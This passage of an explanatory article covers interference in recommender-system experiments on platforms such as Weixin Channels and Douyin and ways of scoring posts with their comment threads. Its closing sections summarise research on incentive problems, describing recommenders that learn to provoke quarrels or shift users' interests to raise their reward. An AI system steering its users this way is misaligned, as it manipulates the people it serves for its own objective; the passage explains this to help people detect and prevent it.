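Launching the treatment would lower the total from 10 to 9, even though the treated videos look better both in total and per slot. Dividing by the number of slots removes the double counting but doesn't correct for the treated videos having reached keener viewers.

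### The Weixin Channels experiment

Both problems appeared in a real test on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. Creators there pay to promote their videos, and an algorithm picks one promoted video each time a viewer reaches a promotional slot. Zhan, Han and colleagues tested a new version of that algorithm in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024).

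The experiment randomised creators because the algorithm has to stay within limits on each creator, such as a budget. Randomising viewers would also have caused interference, since treated viewers could use up a creator's budget and leave none for untreated viewers.

For eight days from May 27, 2024, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three worlds of equal size, with about 1 million videos in all. Viewers could see only videos by creators in their own world. The first world ran an ordinary test, with half the creators on each algorithm. The second used the new algorithm for everyone and the third used the old one for everyone, so comparing those two worlds shows the effect of launching the new algorithm without competition between treated and untreated videos.

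| Measure of engagement | Separate worlds | Ordinary comparisons | Zhan and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No clear effect | Significant gain | No clear effect |
| Second | Significant loss | Significant gain | Significant loss |
| Third | Gain | Gain | Gain |

On the second measure, Zhan and colleagues tried two ordinary comparisons, one based on total responses and one on responses per view. Both had the wrong sign and would have led the platform to launch the worse algorithm. The researchers keep the definitions of the three measures confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the mistake would have mattered to viewers.

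The ordinary test also shows where the error came from. Treated videos made up half of the videos but received 56% of the views. Their viewers differed from those of the untreated videos by 7% to 9% on each of four characteristics that predict engagement.

### Modelling the algorithm and the viewer separately

Zhan and colleagues' estimator needs only the data from the ordinary test. It separately predicts which video the algorithm will pick and how the viewer will respond to it.

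The first model starts from the 15 videos on the shortlist for a slot. Each has a baseline score s₀ and an uplift s₁ that applies only if the video is treated. The chance that video k wins the slot is

p_k = exp(s₀,k + w_k s₁,k) / Σ_j exp(s₀,j + w_j s₁,j)

where w_k is 1 for a treated video and 0 for an untreated one, and the sum runs over the whole shortlist. Treating one video raises the denominator for all the others, which is how the formula represents competition. Neural networks learn the scores from the videos that actually won. The second model predicts z_k, the viewer's response to video k if it wins.

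The estimated effect of a launch for one slot is then

Σ_k z_k × [p_k(all treated) − p_k(none treated)]

In one example, two shortlisted videos, A and B, start with equal scores. Viewers respond to A 10% of the time and to B 4% of the time. The new algorithm multiplies B's exponential term by 1.5 and leaves A's unchanged, so a launch would shift the odds between A and B from 50–50 to 40–60 and lower the response rate from 7% to 6.4%. But in an ordinary test that decides by coin toss whether to treat each video, the treated videos would collect about 6% more responses in total than the untreated ones.

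Neural networks make errors, so a final step uses the gap between the models' predictions and actual outcomes, together with the known treatment probabilities, to cancel most of the effect of small errors on the estimate. A general-purpose neural network that predicted responses directly from the test data, without a separate model of competition, did badly. Its estimate showed a significant loss on the first measure and was far off on the second.

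Using just the shortlists that happened to be all treated or all untreated would not require a model, but only about one in 16,000 would qualify.

The two models assume that a viewer's response doesn't depend on which algorithm picked the video or on what the viewer watched earlier, and that a video's score doesn't depend on whether its rivals are treated. The method suits the last stage of ranking, where few videos remain, better than the first search through a huge catalogue. On Weixin Channels, the choice model fitted well. Given a video that won a slot and one that didn't, it ranked the winner higher about 97% of the time.

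### Competing for a viewer's time

Items can compete even when a treatment doesn't change which ones people see. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, wanted to know whether high-definition livestreams would make people spend more time on the app. It could switch the feature on only for streamers, who compete for viewers' limited time, battery and mobile data.

Farias, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*, give the example of a viewer who has 30 minutes to spend. The viewer watches an ordinary video for 15 minutes and a high-definition one for 20, then uses whatever time is left on the next video. The total is 30 minutes either way, so the feature has no effect on it. An ordinary comparison credits the feature with 5 extra minutes, because it counts the longer first video and ignores the shorter second one. (Farias and colleagues print 2.5 minutes,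 but their formula gives 5.)

The only change in their estimator, Differences-in-Qs, is that it credits each video with all the viewing from that point to the end of the session, including time spent on later videos. In the example, a first video of either kind gets credit for 30 minutes, so the estimated effect is zero.

The correction is generally approximate. If a treatment shifts the viewer's next state, such as the time or battery left, by a small amount δ, the ordinary comparison's error and the true effect can both be proportional to δ, so the error may remain as large as the effect however mild the treatment is. The error of Differences-in-Qs is at most proportional to δ², so it shrinks faster than the effect.

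Farias and colleagues built the estimator into Douyin's testing system, but to protect users' privacy they published mainly results from a simulation calibrated to Douyin's data. In the simulation, high definition makes people watch each stream longer but leave the app sooner. The table gives the average estimate for 100 million viewers, about a day's traffic, with the standard deviation across repeated runs. All figures are percentages of normal viewing time.

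| True effect | Ordinary comparison | Differences-in-Qs | Differences-in-Qs with regression | Unbiased reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | +0.30 ± 0.17 | −0.05 ± 2.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 | −0.01 ± 35.42 |
| −0.17 | +0.99 ± 0.25 | −0.15 ± 2.95 | −0.15 ± 0.03 | −0.17 ± 17.24 |
| −0.50 | +2.95 ± 0.17 | −0.49 ± 2.03 | −0.49 ± 0.03 | −0.50 ± 32.01 |
| −1.89 | +9.43 ± 0.22 | −1.92 ± 2.44 | −1.92 ± 0.04 | −1.89 ± 26.24 |

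The ordinary comparison has the wrong sign every time and is at least five times too large. The unbiased method's estimates vary far too much to be useful. Plain Differences-in-Qs has little bias but is still too noisy to measure effects this small. Adding a simple regression that predicts the rest of each session removes nearly all the noise, but this version still can't reliably measure an effect of 0.01%.

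The regression also protects against small mistakes in the randomisation. When the simulated test treated 50.1% of videos instead of 50%, the estimated gains without the regression were between 2.7% and 5%, while the estimates with it hardly changed. A fault that makes a few streamers disappear from feeds could cause an imbalance like that.

Differences-in-Qs requires that the treatment not change a video's chance of being shown, so it would not have fixed the Weixin Channels test, where the treatment changed those chances. Zhan and colleagues' estimator allows for such changes but, unlike Differences-in-Qs, does not account for one video's effect on how long people watch the next.

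### When both algorithms learn from the same data

Training data is a second source of interference. Platforms usually train their recommendation models on data from all users, including those in both halves of a test, so each algorithm can use what the other learns by showing people new content.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an earlier field experiment in which a large recommendation system showed treated users more recently published content. Untreated users also began to consume more of it, although their algorithm hadn't changed. The experiment randomised whole countries, which makes it less likely that users were copying treated friends. Researchers call the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm depends on data from the other.

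Whether this bias changes which algorithm wins depends on how much each one explores, meaning how often it shows content of unknown value. Suppose the best video found so far is worth 8 to viewers, but an undiscovered one is worth 10. One algorithm gives 5% of its slots to untested videos, which are worth 5 on average. The other always shows the best video found so far.

| Value per slot | Tested together | Used alone |
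|---|---|---|
| Always shows the best-known video | 10 | 8 |
| Gives 5% of slots to untested videos | 9.75 | 9.75 |

In the test, the algorithm that never explores wins by 0.25 because it uses what the other algorithm discovers. Launching it for everyone would lose 1.75. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for standard learning algorithms. When the algorithm that never explores runs alone, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of viewers, but when it shares data with one that explores enough, its total loss stays below a fixed limit.

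The test identifies the better algorithm if the worse one explores too much. In the example, an algorithm that gives 20% of its slots to untested videos would score 9 both in the test and alone, which is below the 5% version in each case. Li and colleagues prove that the ranking also holds in such cases.

An experimenter often doesn't know in advance which kind of algorithm is being tested. Li and colleagues suggest watching the platform's overall average while giving more traffic to the apparent winner. If the average falls, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration. In the example, the average would rise towards 10 at first, then drop towards 8 once the exploring algorithm had too few viewers to find good videos.

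This warning may come late, or not at all, on a real platform. The theory treats each stage as starting with no data, whereas a real system would keep what it learned at earlier stages until it went out of date. The stages also run at different times, so a holiday or a news event could change the average too.

### What small or short tests miss

Shared data can make a new algorithm look better than it is, but a small test can also make it look worse. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define algorithm adaptation bias as the effect measured in a test minus the effect of a full launch once users, creators and models have adjusted. In a small test, the new algorithm learns mostly from data that the old one produced. Creators have little reason to change their work for a small part of their audience, and a multiplayer game may not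 attract enough players at once to be fun. Zheng and Zhao therefore expect that small tests will usually favour the existing system.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games company Roblox, report two kinds of case. Tests of a new thumbnail format found no clear effect, but analyses after each of its two launches found gains, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to ranking goals produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. They give no figures and don't explain how they separated the effect of a launch from other changes over time. The cases show that the bias is plausible, but not how common or large it is.

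A system's response can also outlast the change that caused it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform slightly boosted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. if they showed celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random 10% of users and stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

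In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the rest. The treated group's late-night use rose 14.75% during the campaign, and its total use rose 2.2%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, while the rise in total use lasted about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities and related topics that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender then changed what it showed people. The mix of videos in treated users' feeds did shift for weeks, generally towards topics popular with fans of celebrity content. Viewing of livestreams, which a different system handles, didn't change. But after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in those feeds rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, compared with 3.9% for games, so a previously underestimated interest in celebrities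 can't fully explain the shift.

The recommender pools data across users, so data from the treated group may also have changed the recommendations that untreated users saw. If this raised use in the untreated group too, the measured differences are smaller than the true effects, and Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. Only a tenth of users were in the treated group, which limits how much their data could have affected everyone else's recommendations, but a full launch would remove that limit.

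### What separate worlds cost

Keeping creators and viewers in separate worlds, as the Weixin Channels benchmark did, prevents treated and untreated items from competing. Training separate models for each world also prevents shared learning. But each world has fewer videos to choose from, so a viewer's best match is usually worse than it would be in a larger collection.

*The Price of Isolation* (2026), by Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap, measured this loss by comparing groups of viewers served by identical algorithms on a large content platform. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers, but one could see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. The smaller selection reduced viewing time on such posts by 12.3% and the number of stories watched to the end by 19.0%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the losses were 29.8% and 41.8%.

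Effects on the whole feed were about ten times smaller, because people watched slightly more established content instead. But a test of how a platform promotes new creators would measure the kind of content that was harmed most. Creators whose posts could reach only 10% of viewers also responded by submitting 2.4% fewer posts than those whose posts could reach 70%.

Shen and colleagues describe the loss with the formula

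L = 1 − r^(1/α)

where r is the share of the catalogue that remains, and α is lower when exceptionally good matches are rarer and further above the rest. For viewing time, they estimate α at 14.9. Cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% leaves a seventh of the catalogue, and the formula gives a loss of 12%, as it must, because they used this comparison to set α. It predicts 21% for the 2% world, well short of the observed 30%. In a separate experiment that hid a random tenth of the catalogue from each viewer, it predicted a loss of 0.7%. The measured loss was 1.2%, with a plausible range from 0.5% to 1.9%.

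The formula contains no term for platform size, so under it the loss from isolation would be just as large on a platform with a huge catalogue. Under other assumptions about match quality, the loss would shrink as a platform grows, and the data can't be used to determine which assumptions are right. If the formula is right, keeping the loss of viewing time below 5% requires giving each world 47% of creators and viewers, which leaves room for only one test at a time. Keeping the loss of completed stories below 5% would require giving each world more than half, which is impossible.

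These losses mostly cancel out of the estimated treatment effect, because both worlds in an isolated test have equally small catalogues. But the people in the test get a worse feed, the results are less precise, and the treatment may work differently when there is less to choose from. That last risk also applies to the Weixin Channels benchmark, since each of its worlds contained only a third of the market.

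### When the bias changes the decision

A launch decision often depends only on which option is better, so a biased estimate can still lead to the right choice. The split of views roughly indicates how much competition could distort a comparison of totals. On Weixin Channels, treated videos received 56% of views and untreated ones 44%. If viewers responded equally often to both, the treated videos would still collect 27% more responses. The new algorithm would have to lower responses per view by more than 21% before the treated total fell below the untreated total.

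With a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, the distortion would be only 0.4%, too small to hide a loss of 2%. Even with a lopsided split, the test would still detect a large real gain, but it would exaggerate the size, which matters if the launch is expensive.

To trust a test with an even split, the experimenter still has to check whether both groups of items reached similar viewers and whether a gain for one item shortens the time people spend on the next. In Douyin's simulation, the treatment didn't affect which videos people saw, but the ordinary comparison still gave a result with the wrong sign.

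No design is best for every kind of interference. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, scored six designs by how badly each could perform across a range of plausible interference mechanisms. With this scoring, the best design was randomising users for one advertising dataset, cluster randomisation for one recommendation dataset, and, for another recommendation dataset, a switchback, which moves a whole market back and forth between the two algorithms. They simulated the interference and set the weights for bias, precision and cost themselves, so a platform with other priorities could get a different answer from the same data. Switchbacks also have a weakness when algorithms learn, because what one learns during its turn can carry over into the other's.

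Platforms that run hundreds of tests can't create separate worlds for each one. They could do so occasionally, to check whether an estimator that needs fewer resources gives the same answer, and then rely on that estimator for similar changes. Zhan and colleagues have made this comparison for one change to one algorithm over eight days. Their result is good evidence that the estimator can correct for competition, but the test was too short to show how creators would respond to a launch.

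## Adding linked content to the objective

A platform that has measured a spillover can account for it in ranking in three main ways. It can score each post together with its expected comment thread, add the post's estimated effect on everything else to its score, or keep the item score and limit the harm in linked content. The choice depends on what the platform can predict and how much it trusts its measure of a thread's value.

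### Scoring a post with its thread

The simplest change enlarges the unit of objective from the post to the post with its comments:

s = v_item + P(open) × E[v_thread]

Here v_item is the value of the post by itself, P(open) is the chance that this viewer opens the comments, and E[v_thread] is the expected value of the thread to a viewer who opens it. The formula gives posts A and B from the first section scores of 0.60 and 0.88, so the system picks B. It still computes one score per post and doesn't have to compare whole screens.

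The formula can count some effects twice, because a model trained on ordinary logs already includes part of a thread's effect in its estimate of v_item. A platform could avoid this by estimating v_item from views where it had randomly collapsed the comments.

The formula also covers only the current viewer, so if that viewer writes a comment, the score leaves out the people who read it later. Including more of the thread in the score doesn't help if the platform puts the wrong value on it. Facebook's downstream MSI, for example, included people further along a chain of reshares but counted a quarrel among them as a benefit.

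### Time spent in the comments on Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses something close to an enlarged score. In *Comment Staytime Prediction with LLM-enhanced Comment Understanding*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) predicted how long a viewer would stay in a video's comment section. Their data cover 34,701 users who opened comment sections about 16 million times in October 2023, or roughly 15 times a day each.

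The researchers first trained a language model on three tasks: estimating how long a visit to the comments would last, picking the comment that would attract the most likes and replies, and picking the comments that a particular user would respond to. They then fed the language model's numerical summaries of each video and six of the video's comments, along with facts about the user, into a conventional prediction model.

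The language model improved the predictions only slightly. Given two visits, the most accurate version correctly predicted which would last longer 61.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% without the language model and 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues also ran a two-week test on the live app, where time in the comments was one of several factors in the ranking. Viewers spent 1.27% more time in comment sections and saw 0.81% more comments. The researchers don't report whether people watched more videos or liked what they read.

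Time spent is a poor measure of a thread's value. In Kuaishou's data, visits to the comments got shorter as the average number of likes on the top five rose, up to about 40,000. Zhang and colleagues think that people in less developed threads scroll for longer to find something good. If so, rewarding time in the comments would favour videos whose good comments are hard to find. In Donati and Song's survey, readers spent about as long on supportive comments as on opposing ones, but only the opposing ones reduced support for the organisation.

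### Adding a post's effect on everything else

A post also affects things outside its own thread, for example by taking viewers from other posts. A theorem by Hu and colleagues shows what a platform must add to the direct effect to account for this. Suppose each post independently gets a treatment with probability p, and let W(p) be the expected average outcome across all posts. Then

dW/dp = direct effect + indirect effect

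The left side is the rate at which the average changes as the platform treats slightly more posts. The two effects on the right are averages over posts at the current p. As before, the indirect effect is the total effect that treating one post has on all the others.

The proof is short. Take posts i and k, and let p_k be the chance that k gets the treatment. Averaging over the other posts' treatments, the expected outcome of i is

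p_k × (outcome of i if k is treated) + (1 − p_k) × (outcome of i if k is untreated)

As p_k rises, the expected outcome for post i changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two outcomes, which is the effect of k on i. Adding up these effects over all pairs and dividing by the number of posts gives dW/dp. The pairs where i and k are the same post give the direct effect, and the other pairs give the indirect effect.

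An optimiser that follows only the direct effect can therefore move the average in the wrong direction. Suppose that larger preview images still add 2 to their own post, but the harm to a post now grows with the square of the share of linked posts that have them. If posts have many links, the average is roughly

W(p) = 10 + 2p − 3p²

| Share of posts treated | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum | Average value |
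|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2 | −0.6 | +1.4 | 10.17 |
| 33% | +2 | −2 | 0 | 10.33 |
| 50% | +2 | −3 | −1 | 10.25 |
| 100% | +2 | −6 | −4 | 9.00 |

A platform that followed the direct effect would keep adding larger images past the best point, a third of posts, and end at 9. The total effect is also misleading. It is a loss of 1, so the platform would drop a feature that gains 0.33 when a third of posts have it. Viviano and Rudder (2020), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, make the general point that neither effect is enough to choose a policy.

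The proof also gives a number the system could use to rank posts. Adding up post k's effects on itself and every other post shows how much the total would change if the platform treated k slightly more often. But the theorem requires independent treatments, so the treatment can be a random boost to a post's score but not showing the post, because a feed with 35 places has to leave out one post to show another.

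Hu and colleagues give an estimator of indirect effects that is right on average, but they warn that its estimates can be extremely noisy when posts have even a moderate number of links. The results apply only near the current p. In the example, a platform treating 10% of posts would learn that it should treat more, but not how many more.

### Comparing slightly different treatment rates

Viviano and Rudder estimate the slope of W without knowing who affects whom. They take two similar regions and treat slightly more people in one than in the other. In the image example, treating 51% of posts in one region and 49% in the other would give averages of 10.2397 and 10.2597. Dividing the difference of −0.02 by the treatment gap of 0.02 gives −1, as in the table. The difference is tiny, so each region has to be large. A wider gap makes the difference easier to measure but is less informative about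 the slope at 50%.

Viviano and Rudder used this method with more than 250,000 farmers in 25 counties in Pakistan, where the organisation Precision Development sent out local weather forecasts. In a survey, 80% of farmers said they shared weather information with others. When half the farmers received forecasts, sending them to slightly more farmers improved farmers' beliefs about the next day's weather. When 70% received them, the effect of adding more was close to zero. Viviano and Rudder estimate that stopping at 70% could save about $1 million a year if the programme ran at scale.

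A platform could use countries or language communities as regions. The method assumes that regions respond in the same way to a change in the treatment rate and hardly affect each other. *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (2026) instead proposes learning who affects whom while choosing whom to treat, which removes the need for separate regions.

### Choosing which posts to treat

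Suppose a larger image adds 3 to a popular post but takes a total of 5 from the posts around it. On an obscure post, it adds 2 and takes 1 from others. A platform that considered only direct effects would give larger images to popular posts first. If it also counted spillovers, it would find a net loss of 2 for each popular post given a larger image and a net gain of 1 for each obscure one, so it should enlarge images only on obscure posts.

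Viviano (2019), in *Policy Targeting under Network Interference*, shows how to find such rules from experimental data. The method compares many rules that decide whom to treat based on known characteristics. For each rule, it uses the people in the experiment whose own treatment and number of treated neighbours match what the rule would have produced. It estimates the average outcome under the rule by weighting these people's outcomes according to how likely the match was. It then selects the rule with the highest estimate.

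Viviano tested this on data from an experiment that invited some villagers to insurance information sessions. The invitations also affected whether those villagers' friends bought insurance. In villages that weren't used to choose the rule, it did 2 to 12 percentage points better than methods that ignored the network. It didn't require data on who was friends with whom in those villages. This would be useful for a feed, because a platform often has to decide how to treat a post before it knows which other posts will appear nearby.

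### Setting a limit on harm

A platform that doesn't trust its thread values enough to add them to the score can instead set a limit on average harm and, among the rankings that stay below it, choose the one with the highest total item score.

The comments under post A do the average viewer 0.4 of harm, and those under B do none. If the platform limits average harm to 0.1 per view, it can show A in a quarter of views and B in the rest. Replacing A with B loses 0.2 of item value and prevents 0.4 of harm, so the platform gives up 0.5 of item value for each unit of harm it prevents. Under the enlarged score, which weighs item value and harm equally, the platform would never show A. The limit also doesn't count the benefit of B's helpful comments.

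*Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere, 2026) studies this kind of problem for treatments that spill over within groups. Its main version aims to treat as few people as possible while keeping the average outcome above a target. A platform could adapt this by intervening in as few threads as possible while keeping readers' average experience above a set level.

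They apply their method to a Colombian programme that paid families to keep children in school. Earlier research had found that paying for one child reduced attendance among untreated siblings, especially sisters. A policy that accounted for such effects could reach an attendance target with fewer payments than one that ignored them.

The limit needs a safety margin, because random error can make a harmful policy look acceptable. Suppose a platform tests 100 ranking policies that each cause harm of 1.05 when the limit is 1.00, and each independent estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Each policy has about a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so at least one almost certainly will. If the platform accepts only estimates below 0.85, the chance that any policy passes falls to about 0.3%. Dal Torrione and colleagues also develop margins that are wider for policies with noisier estimates,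 so the platform doesn't have to be equally cautious about every policy.

### Reordering posts and comments for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings that valued comments by their content, rather than by the time people spent on them as in Kuaishou's test. The experiment included 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave some of them the platforms' usual ranking and others one of five alternatives.

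Three of the alternatives changed only posts, for example by adding news from reliable outlets. Two reordered both posts and comments, using software that rated each text:

- *Uprank Bridging* averaged ratings for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The researchers call these qualities "bridging" because they may help people get on across political divides.
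- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started with the same average. It subtracted half the average rating for toxicity and half the average for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and moral outrage.

Both moved items by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50 posts.

Neither used the enlarged score. Each post and comment was rated on its own text, so a nasty thread didn't lower the ranking of the post above it. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to apply better values to posts and comments separately, but not whether a post should rank lower because of its thread.

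| Change relative to the usual ranking | Bridging only | Bridging minus toxic | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation, in standard deviations | −0.015 | −0.042 | −0.029 |
| Facebook, minutes a day | −0.30 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| X, minutes a day | +0.15 | +0.48 | +0.32 |
| Reddit, minutes a day | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Of the three figures in that row, only −0.042 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The experiment was too small to show that demoting toxic content worked better than promoting bridging content alone.

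Across all five alternatives, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap in warmth between the parties averaged about 40 points and narrowed by about 1.5. In recent decades, the gap has widened by about that much every two and a half years. All five alternatives had estimates below zero, but they share one control group, so an unusual control group could have pushed all five in the same direction.

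With toxic content demoted, people spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 12% less on Reddit, but 16% more on X. Their total time on the three sites didn't clearly change. The researchers don't know why X was different. The result shows that reordering a feed without regard to predicted engagement doesn't necessarily reduce use. The paper reports almost the same time figures for all five alternatives combined, including the 0.32-minute rise on X. This looks like an error, because the simple average of the five separate estimates for X is 0.13 minutes.

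#### What the experiment can't show

Both bridging groups had their posts and comments reordered, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reordering posts from that of reordering comments. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations without changing comments, so an effect of this size can occur without better comment threads. A clearer test would reorder only posts for one group, only comments for another, and both for a third.

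The experiment also can't show what would happen if a platform used these rankings for everyone. As in Berry and Taylor's test, participants mostly read comments by people outside the experiment, and commenters had no reason to write differently. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect larger effects from a full launch: it would reach phones, less polarised users would share less polarising material, and journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking.

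These reasons are plausible, but people could also adapt by imitating whatever the software rewards. The team has collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants but hasn't yet analysed the text. That analysis could show whether people who saw kinder comments also wrote kinder ones.

### Where to stop counting

A comment can start a quarrel, which can put someone in a bad mood, which can affect their family. No score can include every consequence, so any cut-off may seem arbitrary. But the cut-off matters little if effects fade quickly. If each step passes on 20% of the effect, the total is

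1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25

and the first two terms capture 96% of it. If each step passes on 80%, the total is 5 and the first two terms capture only 36%. A platform can therefore justify a cut-off by measuring how fast effects fade.

Viviano assumes that spillovers stop at direct neighbours, and extending the method by one step requires data on the neighbours' neighbours. Comparing regions avoids having to choose how far spillovers reach, because a region's average includes every effect on the measured outcome that occurs there during the test. It still misses effects in other regions and habits that take longer to form. A platform that sets a limit on harm has to specify which harm it counts, and the harm may move elsewhere. If the platform limits insults in public comments, for example, people may send them as private messages.

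### Who decides what a thread is worth

Readers disagree about what makes a good thread. Some value an angry argument among friends, and hiding toxic content made participants in one of the earlier experiments lonelier. The qualities in the bridging score reflect the judgment of the researchers and of Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the software, and many users might choose different ones.

A platform that leaves comment threads out of an item's score still judges their value, because it treats them all as worth zero. It could instead ask a random sample of readers whether a thread was worth their time and train its predictions on the answers. This would at least measure readers' own views, though it would miss effects they don't notice.

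The objective could also value content that appeals to people who usually disagree. One of the posts-only alternatives in the Challenge used a language model to predict whether both Republicans and Democrats would find a post valuable. It had no clear effect on polarisation and reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so broad appeal isn't an obviously better standard.

A limit requires less agreement than a full score. People who disagree about sarcasm may still agree that a thread shouldn't contain threats.

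### When predictions are poor

A new post has no comments yet, so the system must predict what its thread will be like from its topic, author and likely audience. Even with real comments as input, Kuaishou's model was only moderately better than chance at predicting which visits would last longer. Adding a noisy estimate could make the ranking worse, especially because the top-ranked posts will often be those whose threads the system has overrated.

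The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move it further when the predictions are less reliable. Suppose the average thread is worth 0 and the evidence justifies keeping only 30% of each predicted difference from that average. A's thread then counts as −0.3 instead of −1.0, and B's as +0.06 instead of +0.2. If 40% of viewers open the comments, the scores are

A: 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.88

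B: 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.82

The platform would show A, as it would without the thread term. When the predictions are unreliable, the enlarged score therefore stays close to the item score, and the thread term changes the order only when two posts are nearly tied. The term has more influence as the predictions improve.

### When commenters game the score

If a post's rank depends on its thread, opponents can attack the post by writing nasty comments. Making B's thread as bad as A's would cut B's score from 0.88 to 0.40, below A's 0.60. The lower score would correctly describe what readers get, but it would also punish B's author for other people's behaviour. Authors could also inflate their own scores by arranging friendly comments from second accounts.

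People could also tailor their comments to score well with the software. Stray and colleagues originally planned to reward nuance, but dropped that rating because it mostly measured comment length. On a platform that used it, people could have gained readers by padding their comments. The experiment didn't test for this kind of gaming, because the extension only changed what participants saw, so commenters outside the experiment had nothing to gain.

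People can game item scores too. On a feed that rewards replies, they can promote a post by starting a fight under it. An enlarged score would remove that incentive but create a new one to sabotage posts with bad replies. To make sabotage harder, a platform could score the thread as readers will see it, after the comment ranking has moved the worst replies out of sight. Bad replies would then lower the post's score only if the comment ranking left them visible. In that case, the platform could slow down or hide new comments before demoting the post, so that the author wouldn't lose readers because of somebody else's insults.

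## Leaving some effects out of the objective

Enlarged scores and limits on harm both tie a ranking system's success to what happens in comment threads. A system that earns points for good threads can earn more by predicting threads better, but also by changing who comments, for example by driving away people who argue. The opposite proposal deliberately leaves some effects out of the objective, so that the system gains nothing by causing them. A path-specific objective does this by counting only effects that travel along permitted causal paths.

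### When steering pays

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such incentives with a causal influence diagram. It has nodes for the system's decision, for things in the world and for the reward, and arrows for what affects what. A post that may start a quarrel can affect the reward in two ways:

post shown → reactions to the post → reward

post shown → quarrels in the comments → reward

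Suppose a heated post scores 1.0 from reactions to the post itself and another 0.5 from the quarrels it starts, because quarrels bring replies and the platform rewards replies. A calm post scores 1.2 and starts no quarrels. The system picks the heated post because its total of 1.5 is higher.

Now imagine that the system still shows the heated post, but the quarrels are as they would have been under the calm one. The reward falls from 1.5 to 1.0. When such a swap changes the expected reward of every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the variable that changed, here the quarrels. In symbols, the condition is

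E[U(Q_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward and Q_d is the level of quarrelling that some other decision d would have produced.

The diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. An unbroken chain of arrows must run from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. If no path leads from quarrels to the reward, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. But the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and if it leaves out an arrow that should be there, the test can wrongly rule an incentive out.

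An incentive in this sense excludes side effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed anyway. The same test applies to the heated post. If the calm post were guaranteed to bring the same quarrels, it would earn 1.7 and the system would switch to it, so by this definition the system shows the heated post in order to cause quarrels.

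Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that changes a user's opinions because people with stronger emotions click more predictably. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. It would still gain by showing posts the user likes, but would have no incentive to change those preferences. If the prediction included the effect of earlier posts, the incentive to change them would return.

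### Incentives that selection reveals

X's formula predicts how one viewer will react to one post. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a model trained only on such immediate reactions can still learn to change its users in ways that improve its later results. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as the mix of people who use a service. The incentive to cause this shift is hidden if the algorithm doesn't act on it.

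One test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that learns only from the current round should therefore defect, and ordinary learning algorithms did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its current round. Selection had favoured agents that benefited from their own earlier choices. Even without selection, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. These agents usually repeated their last choice, so they tended to be cooperating when they received the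 higher rewards from earlier cooperation.

They then simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed its users' interests more. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

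A platform does something similar when it tests several ranking models, keeps the one with the most engagement after a few weeks, and builds the next versions from it. Even if each model learns only from immediate reactions, this process favors models that change users in lasting ways that raise engagement.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner got the benefit of its influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

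### Later evidence

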